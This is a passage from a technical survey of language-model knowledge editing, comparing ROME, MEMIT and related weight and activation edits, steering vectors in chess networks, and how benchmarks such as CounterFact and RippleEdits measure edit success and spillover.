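| Neighbourhood margin | 5.0 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

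The margins show a weakening that the percentages don't. GPT-2 XL gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of paraphrases, but its average margin falls from 97.9 points on the edited prompt to 62.7 on paraphrases. A linear trigger would produce this kind of result, because a paraphrase that receives most of the change can still make the new answer more probable, by a smaller margin. Similarly, many neighbours may receive some of the change without the model's answer switching.

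The neighbourhood score depends heavily on how a method changes the weights, as other methods in the same test show. Ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL matched ROME's efficacy of 100.0% but lowered the neighbourhood score to 40.4%. A version of fine-tuning that keeps every weight close to its old value scored 70.3% on neighbours but only 48.7% on paraphrases. MEND, which trains a second network to propose weight changes, dropped to 5.5% on neighbours in a version trained on CounterFact. All of these edits were in the weights while the model answered the neighbourhood prompts, so each could affect those answers, but the drop in score ranged from 2.7 to 72.6 percentage points.

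### Whether the edits stay in the model

Meng and colleagues say that ROME edits one fact at a time, but not whether they restored the original weights after each edit. If they didn't, GPT-2 XL would have contained 7,500 false facts by the end of the test. Later results leave little doubt that they did restore them. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports tests of ROME on GPT-J without restoring the weights. ROME's scores held up to 10 edits and declined from 32 onward. GPT-J could hardly have reached 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% in the earlier test with up to 2,000 edits accumulating in it.

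EasyEdit, a widely used toolkit from the group ZJUNLP, has a setting that controls whether ROME edits accumulate. According to its documentation, each edit builds on the previous ones by default, but starts from the original weights if `keep_original_weight` is on. Two researchers who both report scores for "ROME on 1,000 facts" may therefore have run very different experiments.

In the original evaluation, each edit was probably in force for 13 scored prompts (the edited one, two paraphrases and ten neighbours) and ten more that the model continued at length. The edit was persistent in the sense that matters for the trigger, because nobody chose which of these prompts it acted on. But the test doesn't show whether an edit survives long use or further edits. The 75.4% therefore reflects the damage from a change that applies everywhere but not from accumulated changes, so accumulation can't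 explain any difference between these scores and those of board edits.

Anyone who keeps a copy of ROME's two vectors can undo the edit exactly by subtracting their product from the matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that the edit can often be undone without the vectors. They split an edited matrix into rank-one parts, ordered by strength. In GPT-2 XL, where the matrix has about ten million entries, the strongest part had almost the same direction as ROME's update (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction).

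Removing that one part restored the model's original next token for 87.1% of 310 edits, and removing the eleven strongest parts raised the rate to 94.5%. Recovery rates were lower in newer models, where the update spreads across several of the strongest parts or resembles them less closely. The rates reached at most 80.0% for Llama 3 and 62.9% for Qwen2.5. A model trained to predict the inserted object from the edited matrix alone was up to 99% accurate.

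### Many edits at once

MEMIT keeps ROME's two halves but makes many edits in one batch. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector $\delta$ that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream at the subject's last token. MEMIT adds $\delta$ at the last of a range of layers, which in GPT-J is layers 3 to 8. An MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so changing the stream by $\delta$ has the same effect as changing the output of layer 8's MLP by $\delta$. In GPT-J, MEMIT caps the length of $\delta$ at three quarters of the original activation's length, so $\delta$ is not necessarily small.

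The second half can no longer demand an exact result for one key, as ROME does. Instead it uses least squares, which balances the errors on the new facts against changes to the outputs for ordinary keys:

$$\Delta = R K^{\top}\left(\lambda C + K K^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the edited subjects, and the columns of $R$ are the changes that the matrix should produce for them. $C$ is now the average over ordinary keys, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the edit preserves old outputs. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J. In their tests, a larger $\lambda$ raised the neighbourhood score but lowered the efficacy and paraphrase scores.

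For a single fact in a single layer, this formula leads back to ROME's trigger. With $q = k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*$, any key $k$ receives the desired change multiplied by

$$g(k)\,\frac{q}{\lambda + q}$$

MEMIT then makes ROME's edit at a reduced strength. In the two-entry example, $q$ is 4/3, so with $\lambda = 1$ the edited subject receives 57% of the change and the neighbour 29%. A batch adds one fixed vector per fact, each with its own linear trigger. The least-squares solution fits all these triggers together, which reduces how much one fact's trigger responds to another fact's key.

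Gupta and colleagues tested how much the difference between the two formulas matters. They made single edits to 1,000 CounterFact facts, always in one layer, using a revised version of ROME. On GPT-2 XL the two methods scored almost the same, with paraphrase scores of 97.9% for ROME and 97.85% for MEMIT, and neighbourhood scores of 75.31% and 75.21%. On Llama 2, MEMIT had a lower paraphrase score than ROME (91.7% compared with 96.7%) and a higher neighbourhood score (82.83% compared with 80.79%), as one would expect from a weaker edit with the same trigger. Gupta and colleagues also derived EMMET, a batch version of ROME that requires exact results for every fact in the batch, and it performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000.

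MEMIT's other addition is to spread the change over several layers. It first edits the lowest layer in the range to supply one sixth of the change. It then runs the model again, measures what is still missing, edits the next layer to supply one fifth of that, and continues until the last layer has to supply the whole remainder. If every layer delivered only 60% of its target, editing a single layer would leave 40% of the change missing, but editing six in succession would leave about 15%, because each later edit also makes up for some of the earlier shortfall.

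With 10,000 CounterFact edits in the model at the same time, Meng and colleagues measured these scores:

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME without restoring the weights | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

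GPT-NeoX has 20 billion weights. These scores are a harder test of persistence than ROME's original ones, because each neighbourhood prompt is run on a model with 10,000 edits instead of one. MEMIT's neighbourhood score on GPT-J is still only 9.8 percentage points below the unedited model's, while a single ROME edit lowered the score by 4.1 points. The methods and test sets differ, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable, but the damage clearly doesn't grow in proportion to the number of edits.

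Most of MEMIT's running time goes to activation editing. For the 10,000 facts, finding the vectors took 6.54 hours and writing them into the weights took 0.90 hours.

### What the writing step loses

If an edit written into the weights performs worse than the activation it is meant to reproduce, some of the apparent weakness of weight editing comes from converting the activation into a weight change. Two papers measure this gap for MEMIT and related methods.

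In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) compared the model's predictions when the ideal activation was in place with its predictions after the weight update. They measured perplexity, here the average of one divided by the probability of the new answer, so a perfect edit scores 1. They made 1,000 edits per run with MEMIT and with PMET, a variant that also optimises the output of attention. When the gap between the two scores was too large, they repeated the procedure on the edited model. The accuracy in the table is stricter than efficacy, because the new answer has to be the most probable next token.

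| Method and model | Perplexity gap after one round | Gap after repeats (total rounds) | Accuracy, first to last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 11,359.60 | 0.47 (4) | 79.00 to 99.67 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 1.22 | 0.03 (2) | 99.00 to 99.33 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 198.79 | 4,664.24 (2) | 91.67 to 14.33 |
| PMET, GPT-2 XL | 103,785.71 | 0.42 (10) | 21.67 to 99.33 |
| PMET, Llama 2 | 3.32 | 0.09 (2) | 94.33 to 95.33 |

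The gaps can be huge even when most edits succeed, because a single new answer with a probability of one in ten million adds 10,000 to the average perplexity over 1,000 edits. The accuracies are a better measure of the loss, which was large for GPT-2 XL and small for GPT-J. Each repeat also searches for a new ideal activation, but Baghel and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the repeated writing, because the ideal activation's own perplexity barely changed. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, good activations were therefore available from the start, but the first write failed to reproduce some of them.

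The runs that closed the gap also did worse on neighbourhood prompts, where the share with the old answer as the most probable token fell from 75.00% to 68.67%. For MEMIT on Llama 2, a second round ruined the model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, measured the gap in the activations. They edited five layers of Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts updates to directions that protected knowledge doesn't use. After all five updates, about 33% of the intended change was missing at the last edited layer, measured by the length of the missing vector. They attribute this to each layer writing less than its share, because the formula also has to preserve old outputs, and to later layers distorting what earlier ones have written.

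Chen and colleagues state that neither problem arises with a single layer. This is true of ROME, whose formula enforces the exact output for $k^*$, but not of least squares. In their own measurements, even more of the change was missing when AlphaEdit was limited to one layer than when it used five.

The search for the activation often overshoots what the new answer requires, so a missing third of the vector doesn't make a third of the edits fail. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the finished update by various factors, the best overall score came at 0.9, slightly below the original strength. Larger factors improved efficacy but harmed neighbours. This trade-off follows from the trigger formula, because multiplying the update increases the amount that neighbours and the edited subject receive by the same factor.

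Neither paper isolates the loss for a single ROME edit. In its MEMIT comparison, the first includes ROME only after 1,000 accumulated edits, when the model had already collapsed. The algebra shows where a loss could arise. At the subject's last token, if the layers below produce the key $k$, the substitution puts out $v^*$ and the edited matrix puts out $\hat{W}k$. The difference is

$$\hat{W}k - v^* = \hat{W}(k - k^*)$$

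This difference disappears when the key in the actual prompt equals the average key $k^*$, or when the edited matrix gives the same output for both. The edited matrix also acts on every other token in the prompt, while the substitution changes just one.

On the edited prompt, these differences can't matter much. The search for $v^*$ stops when the loss reaches 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of at least about 95% for the new answer. After the weights were edited, GPT-2 XL still gave the new answer a probability 97.9 percentage points higher than the original answer's on average. The drop to 62.7 points on paraphrases is harder to explain. The trigger may deliver too little of the change there, or $v^*$ itself may work less well in a different sentence. Substituting $v^*$ directly in the paraphrases, with the original weights, would separate these explanations. If the margin stayed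 at 62.7 points, the writing step would not be the cause of the drop.

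## When an activation edit and a weight edit are the same operation

ROME first finds an activation and then approximates it with a weight change. For some edits the conversion is exact, so editing the activations and editing the weights give the same output on every input. Such an edit can move between activations and weights without changing how long it lasts or where it acts.

### A constant vector is a bias

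An MLP of the kind in the chess networks multiplies its second matrix $W$ by the list of numbers $u_i$ for token $i$ and then adds a stored vector, the bias $\beta$. Suppose an experimenter adds a fixed vector $s$ to the residual stream after this layer, at every token:

$$(W u_i + \beta) + s = W u_i + (\beta + s)$$

The left side is an activation edit on the original model, and the right side is an ordinary forward pass through a model with a different bias. The two are equal for every token of every input, so nobody could tell from the model's outputs which edit the experimenter had made. Karvonen points out that the bias version also needs no extra computation when the model runs.

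Karvonen's player-skill vector is an edit of this kind. It is the difference between the network's average activations over 2,000 high-skill games and its average activations over 2,000 low-skill games. Karvonen added a multiple of this vector to the MLP biases of the last five layers of the 16-layer network and the last four of the 8-layer one. The networks then played 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, rated roughly 1,300. In a second set of 5,000 games, each game started from a position reached by 20 random moves. The win rates count a draw as half a win.

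| Network and starting board | No edit (%) | Skill vector added (%) | Skill vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, randomised | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, randomised | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the vector helped far more on randomised boards than on standard ones, where there was less lost ability to restore. Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves resemble weak play, so the network predicts weak moves to follow. In support of this, a probe for playing strength classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

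The chess work therefore contains both a persistent edit and a single-context edit, each made by adding vectors to the residual stream of the same networks. Karvonen derived the skill vector only from turns 25 to 35, but it was effective at all stages of the game, and more than 98% of the networks' moves were still legal.

The edit had one large advantage over a fact edit, though. It was meant to change the network's strength in every game, so there was no input on which it should have stayed inactive, and the test has no equivalent of ROME's neighbourhood prompts. The main check for damage was whether moves stayed legal. If the vector is too strong, the network starts to produce illegal moves and even random characters.

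The equivalence also requires a bias to edit, and some newer models have none in their MLPs. *Transmuting prompts into weights* describes a workaround for Google's Gemma 3. The workaround changes the MLP's second matrix so that the output shifts by about the desired vector on a set of recorded inputs. The shift now depends on the input, so the match is only approximate. Adding a bias to the architecture would make it exact again.

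### A vector that depends on a neuron

Each number in $u$ is the activation of one MLP neuron, and each neuron has its own column in $W$. The matrix product is a sum over neurons:

$$W u = \sum_j u_j\, w_j$$

Adding $s$ to column $w_j$ therefore adds $u_j s$ to the output. A program that read neuron $j$ during the forward pass and added $u_j s$ to the output would have the same effect, so *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit to such columns as a steering vector with a condition attached. In Beckmann and Queloz's idealised example, one neuron is active only for text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Editing that neuron's column would change the model permanently but affect only text about the bridge.

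Real neurons are rarely that selective. In the Qwen2.5 model that Koltcov and colleagues edited, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of which is the output of a smooth function that is almost never exactly zero. The edit would therefore add at least a little of $s$ almost everywhere.

Koltcov and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with such edits, in which a language model was asked to repair a smaller one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that tended to repeat itself endlessly while reasoning. The larger model changed 64 columns in each of two layers, about 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. There was no comparison with random edits of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of columns and directions.

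A column edit has the form $W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is $s$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector that picks out one neuron. ROME's $\mathbf{b}$ combines many neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the general point that a rank-one weight change "is a steering vector with an input-dependent weight".

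ROME could therefore run as an activation edit. A program would compute the trigger $g(k)$ at each token, add the change scaled by $g(k)$ to the MLP's output, and leave the weights unchanged. Every CounterFact score, including the neighbourhood score, would be the same apart from rounding, so storing the change in weights can't be what makes ROME disturb its neighbours.

### From steering vectors to weights

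*Steer2Edit* starts with steering vectors and produces rank-one weight changes, but the result is not an exact translation. The method treats each attention head's output matrix, and each MLP neuron's output column, as a separate component $W_i$. For each layer, it computes a vector $v_i$, the difference between the average outputs when the model's response shows the desired behaviour and when it doesn't. The edit is

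$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, \hat{v}_i \hat{k}_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{v}_i = \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}, \qquad \hat{k}_i = \frac{W_i^{\top} v_i}{\|W_i^{\top} v_i\|}$$

and its strength is

$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(c_i)\,\frac{\max(|c_i| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}, \qquad c_i = \cos(v_i,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the component's average input, so $c_i$ measures how closely the component's typical output points along $v_i$. The setting $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing, and $\alpha$ controls how many components the method leaves unchanged. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a component with $c_i = 0.1$ stays unchanged, one with $c_i = 0.3$ gets a strength of 0.5, and one with $c_i = -0.6$ gets −2.

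Substituting $\hat{k}_i$ shows what the edit does to a given input $h$. The part of the component's output that lies along $v_i$ changes from $\hat{v}_i^{\top} W_i h$ to

$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_i}{\|W_i^{\top}\hat{v}_i\|}\right)\hat{v}_i^{\top} W_i h$$

The edit multiplies what the component already contributes in that direction, so it changes nothing for inputs where that contribution is zero. Ordinary steering would add the full vector even for those inputs.

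*Steer2Edit* compares these weight edits with three methods that steer activations while the model runs. It tests refusal of harmful requests, preference for truthful answers, and length of reasoning, on two models each. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, the weight edits beat the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. One steering method came close on safety in one model but did much worse on the other two goals.

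Both kinds of edit were in force throughout each test, and a program could apply the same component-level rule to activations and get the same outputs, so these results don't establish that editing weights is better than editing activations. The edits differ in which components they change and on which inputs. The weight edits also had several settings to tune on validation data for each task, while the basic steering method had only its strength, which may account for some of the gap.

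### Limits of the equivalence

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) convert weight changes into steering vectors. They start with LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to a model's weight matrices, and calculate how each layer's activation begins to shift as the adapter's strength rises from zero. This shift depends on the input, so they average it over a set of samples to get one vector for all inputs.

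They also prove that the mean squared error from averaging is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between any two inputs and $Q$ bounds how quickly the shift can change from one input to another. A weight change that has nearly the same effect on every input can therefore be converted to an activation edit with little error. They report that their vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods.

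A fact edit is the opposite case. Averaging ROME's change over ordinary text would give a constant vector that still points towards Paris but pushes every token by the same small amount, whether or not the text mentions the Space Needle.

An activation edit doesn't have to be constant. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, train edits that are functions of the current activation and apply them to every input. They show that, for small changes, editing an MLP's input closely resembles editing its weights, except that it can't account for changes to the second weight matrix. Editing the MLP's output can account for those changes.

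The best position tested was after the whole layer, where the edit also covers attention and the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. Edits there came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full retraining on average, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters as the model has weights. These edits are as persistent as retrained weights.

Even so, the two kinds of edit can't always replace each other. Changing an MLP's second matrix doesn't affect the part of the stream that bypasses the MLP, whereas a linear edit after the layer acts on the sum of that part and the MLP's output. Training both kinds of edit together raised accuracy by up to 3.8% over either one alone.

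### Context as a weight change

A single-context edit can also have a counterpart in the weights, if that counterpart only has to work for one token. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show this for the effect of context. Take a token whose prediction depends on some earlier text. Let $r'$ be the vector that attention passes to the MLP when the earlier text is present, $r$ the vector when it is absent, and $W_1$ the MLP's first matrix. Then the change

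$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{W_1(r' - r)\,r^{\top}}{\|r\|^2}$$

makes up for the missing text, because

$$(W_1 + \Delta W_1)\,r = W_1 r + W_1(r' - r) = W_1 r'$$

The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as before, so it gives the same output. The proof assumes that $r$ isn't zero and that the MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix. This simple version also leaves out the residual stream. When the stream carries $r$ past the MLP, the layer needs a second change, which adds $r' - r$ to its final bias. In a network with several layers, every layer needs its own pair of changes.

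Dherin and colleagues checked the full version in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with the context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million. No weights change when a model reads a prompt, so the result shows that a different calculation, which the model never performs, would give the same output.

They suggest that steering vectors and ROME's edits act on the same mechanism a model uses to adapt to its context. The identity is weak evidence for this, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. A matrix has many more entries than a single token can constrain, so a suitable weight change almost always exists.

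In fact, there are infinitely many. Dherin and colleagues prove that a rank-one change works for the chosen token whenever it has the form

$$\frac{W_1(r' - r)\,w^{\top}}{w \cdot r}$$

where $w$ can be any vector for which $w \cdot r$ isn't zero. They use $w = r$ because it gives the smallest change. ROME makes a different choice for its own matrix, using $C^{-1}k^*$ to limit the disturbance to ordinary text. On the chosen token, all these changes have the same effect. They differ only on other tokens, so matching an activation edit in one context leaves open how the weight edit will behave elsewhere.

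The next token has a different $r$ and usually needs a different weight change. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions and layers, which also have their own updates. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single weight change can reproduce a context's effect exactly. A compromise is to choose the weight change with the smallest total squared error over a set of example tokens. In a small regression model, this worked better on new inputs as the number of examples grew from 1 to 100.

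*Transmuting prompts into weights* tested the compromise on the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. The original model had the instruction or data in its prompt, and the edited model ran without it.

| Task | Original model with the prompt text (%) | Edited model without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
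| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The edited model found only 42.7% of the dictionary's values when the questions used wordings that weren't used to compute the edit. When the dictionary had only one or two entries, it still found all of them. The paper doesn't report how the original model, with the dictionary in its prompt, scored on the new wordings, so some of the drop may come from harder questions. The general pattern still makes sense, because "Multiply the numbers" requires the same operation on every input, while a dictionary requires a different answer for each key, and a single edit has to fit them all.

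The moves of an Othello game are also a context. For the token of the latest move, one could write both their whole effect and the effect of an edited disc as weight changes. These changes would be out of date after the next move.

### A missing pawn in the bias

The board edit in chess subtracts a vector, such as the one for "my pawn on c2", just as the skill edit adds one. Arithmetically, an experimenter could also subtract that vector from the biases permanently. Karvonen didn't test this, so what follows is only reasoning.

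In the position for which the experimenter chose the edit, the network might well behave as though the pawn were gone. But every ordinary game begins with a white pawn on c2, so the network would misread the board from the first move. It might, for example, try to move the queen from d1 to c2 while the pawn is still there. Once the pawn had moved or been captured, the edit would be redundant, because pawns can't move backwards and so no white pawn could stand on c2 again.

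Even a redundant edit could do harm, because the vector would still shift the activations at every character, and deleting the c2 pawn made the network's other pawns less distinct. The vector also has no clear meaning when Black is about to move, because "my pawn on c2" would then refer to a black pawn one step from promotion, and Karvonen trained separate probes for the two sides.

In Karvonen's test of the ordinary board edit, legal moves on the real board dropped to 85.4%, which gives a rough idea of how much a changed bias would reduce legal play. The loss in an average position could be smaller, because the network isn't usually about to move the missing piece, or larger, because a changed bias would also affect all the earlier characters of the game.

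If the changed bias were scored like a ROME edit, it could do well on the chosen position and badly on other games, because the vector would also be active in games where it doesn't belong. This wouldn't show that the network represents pawns poorly, or that biases are a bad place for edits, since the skill vector worked in the same place. A program could check the list of moves and apply the edit only in the chosen game, but that would be the same as the original board edit.

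A false fact about the Space Needle is supposed to hold in every text that mentions the Space Needle, and the name identifies where the edit applies. The moves of a chess game contain no similar cue that the pawn on c2 should be missing.

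## Applying the edit in the right places

The name of the Space Needle is a usable but imperfect cue for an edit. A text may refer to the building as "the tower" or "it", or it may include the name before a question about something else. A board edit avoids this problem because the experimenter decides where it applies. A persistent edit has to work on texts that nobody has checked beforehand, so it can miss an input that it should change or change one that it should leave alone.

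### Why a linear trigger trades misses for spillover

ROME's trigger $g(k)$ sets the share of the change that a token receives. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every prompt switches to the new answer once it receives a share $\tau$, and that someone multiplies the whole edit by a strength $s$. The edit then works on every rewording and spares every neighbouring subject only if

$$s \cdot \min_{\text{rewordings}} g(k) \;\ge\; \tau \;>\; s \cdot \max_{\text{neighbours}} g(k)$$

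If $\tau = 0.6$ and a neighbour receives 0.50 of the change, then at the original strength a rewording that receives 0.80 switches to the new answer and the neighbour doesn't. But a rewording that receives only 0.40 needs $s = 1.5$, and at that strength the neighbour receives 0.75 and switches too. No strength can switch this rewording without also switching the neighbour, because the neighbour matches the trigger better. A threshold that ignored weak matches would prevent the small effects on unrelated text, but it couldn't make the rewording match better than the neighbour.

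In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive a similar floor for rewordings and ceiling for unrelated inputs, and show that real keys often violate both. Using 100 CounterFact samples in Llama 2, they compared each subject's key with the keys of altered versions, on a scale where the original scores 1. Rephrasing the subject, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally brought the similarity below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. When 512 tokens of unrelated text were put in front, the similarity ranged between 0.2 and 0.9. The keys of different people, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped.

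The trigger also has to sit at a suitable token. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that ROME got 77.9% of edited questions and 68.4% of their paraphrases right when it made the edit at the end of the subject's name, but only 44.1% and 23.6% when it made the edit at the last token of the question. The drop is plausible because the key at the end of a question can depend on every word in it.

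### Rewordings, long contexts and doubt

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested whether edits survive the kind of text a chatbot receives. They made one edit at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat, let the model write freely, and counted the edit as successful if the new answer appeared. In some tests, they preceded the question with a Wikipedia profile of the subject that did not contain the old answer. A "noisy" version added an unrelated subject's profile before the first profile. In the doubt test, the user questioned the new answer or suggested the old one.

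Their comparison includes two methods that do not change the model's weights. SERAC stores edits separately and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt.

| Prompt (CounterFact facts) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | SERAC (%) | IKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Rewording | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
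| Fill-in-the-blank version | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Edited prompt after noisy context | 51.7 | 79.9 | 42.2 | 98.3 |
| Noisy context, pronoun instead of the name | 20.2 | 37.8 | 3.2 | 92.3 |
| User raises doubts | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

Pronouns are hard for ROME because "it" or "she" gives the trigger little to match. The edit can therefore act only where the name appears earlier in the text, and attention has to carry the effect from there to the question.

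When users expressed doubt, however, IKE did worst of all, even though its edit exists only in the prompt, so an edit doesn't have to be persistent to fail when a user objects. The old answer appeared in 40.7% of ROME's responses to doubt, although some of these may only repeat the user's suggestion.

Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 chat with models in which MEMIT had successfully edited a single fact. GPT-4 approached that fact through related topics. In 38% of 50 dialogues, the model first gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without settling on either. Human annotators found obvious fabrications in 78% of the dialogues, but an unedited chatbot also makes things up, so the edit can't have caused all of these.

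CounterFact may make fact editing look easier than it is. The unedited Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8% of the benchmark's prompts with the original answer, and 57.0% when given instructions and examples, so many of these edits overwrite facts the model barely knows. Edits to facts about popular subjects, which models tend to know better, failed more often when the prompt was reworded. Board edits don't have the advantage of overwriting weak knowledge, because they must override a position that probes can read with about 99% accuracy.

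Part of this test could be applied to board games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, just as a question about the same fact can be worded in different ways, and a researcher could check whether an edit works equally well after each order. This would test the vector but not the trigger, because the experimenter would still choose where to add the vector. Doubt has no real counterpart in a network whose only input is moves. The closest would be to continue the game with a move that is legal on the real board but not on the edited one.

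### Letting the model write the whole answer

A model can score well on efficacy without writing the answer itself, because many later evaluations use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct answer token by token and checks whether the model predicts each next token. After "Massachusetts", a model may well predict "Institute of Technology" even if it has no information about where the person works.

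Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show how much teacher forcing can inflate scores. On questions where the unedited Llama 3 disagreed with the benchmark's answer, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens under teacher forcing.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead tested edits by ordinary question answering in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, made a single edit for each one in a fresh copy of the model, and had another language model judge the new answer. On Llama-2-7B-chat, success averaged 38.5% across six methods, compared with about 96% in the usual kind of test. Success varied widely by method, from 1.2% for GRACE to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

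To find the cause, Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, changing one part of the test at a time. The first two rows start from the same teacher-forced test, and each later row starts where the one above it ends.

| Change to the test | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put task instructions before the question | 98.5 to 93.0 | 96.5 to 90.7 | 99.8 to 41.2 |
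| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 98.5 to 96.7 | 96.5 to 92.9 | 99.8 to 99.6 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 96.7 to 95.4 | 92.9 to 88.6 | 99.6 to 99.2 |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 95.4 to 47.8 | 88.6 to 46.1 | 99.2 to 30.1 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to teacher forcing combined with cutting the answer off at the correct length. For ROME, removing teacher forcing alone lowers the score by only 1.8 points on a bare question, and by 7.9 when instructions come first. Almost all of the loss comes from letting the model keep writing after the correct answer, because it then repeats itself or adds something irrelevant or false.

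The new answer did appear in these cases, so they aren't misses. They are also hard to attribute entirely to the edit, because a model without chat training may run on after a bare question anyway. GRACE's fall from 99.8% to 41.2% is more clearly a miss, because the added instructions can move the activation too far from the stored key.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure and warns that, after aggressive weight updates, many methods do well under teacher forcing but much worse in free generation.

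In Othello, a move is a single token, so teacher forcing can't inflate the score of a board edit. The chess test already uses free generation, because Karvonen had the network write complete moves. But a move is only a few characters long, which leaves little room for the kind of trouble Yang and colleagues found. A stricter test would let the network continue for several moves from the edited board.

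### Logical consequences

A changed fact should change other facts too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits benchmark to test this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Carminowe should then have Prince as a sibling. The answers may also change for questions about the profession of Prince's sibling and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The edit should also hold when a question calls him "Prince Roger Nelson".

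They counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact itself, and they left out questions that relied on facts the model didn't know. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over recent, random and popular facts, ROME and MEMIT scored as follows:

| Test | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implications, such as the reversed sibling relation | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object, such as the sibling's profession | 37.9 | 35.3 |
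| Questions that describe the subject indirectly | 37.7 | 39.1 |

Aliases were much easier, with at least 86.8% in every setting.

ROME's design suggests why the other tests are hard. Questions about Carminowe's sibling or "the founder of Paisley Park Records" don't contain Prince's name, so the trigger has nothing to match. In the second case, even if the model identifies Prince, it may do so at a later layer than the edited one. When a question names Prince, the trigger fires, but ROME optimised the vector to make the model output "Nicholas Carminowe", not to help it look up Carminowe's profession.

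A later test fits this explanation better than the original one. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested ROME on 120 edits from the popular part of RippleEdits. ROME succeeded on 0% of the indirect questions in GPT-2 XL and 4% in Llama 2. The two studies select their edits and questions differently, which may explain some of the gap between these rates and 37.7%.

But missed triggers can't explain all the failures. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, and the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. It declined to answer in 45%, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. In these other cases, the edit had changed something, but not in the way the new fact implies.

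They also tried putting the change in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". This beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA. The change was confined to one context, and the experimenter chose where to apply it, but the prompt also presented the new fact as text, which every layer can draw on. The two methods therefore differ in more than how long the edit lasts, so the result is not clear evidence for confining an edit to one context.

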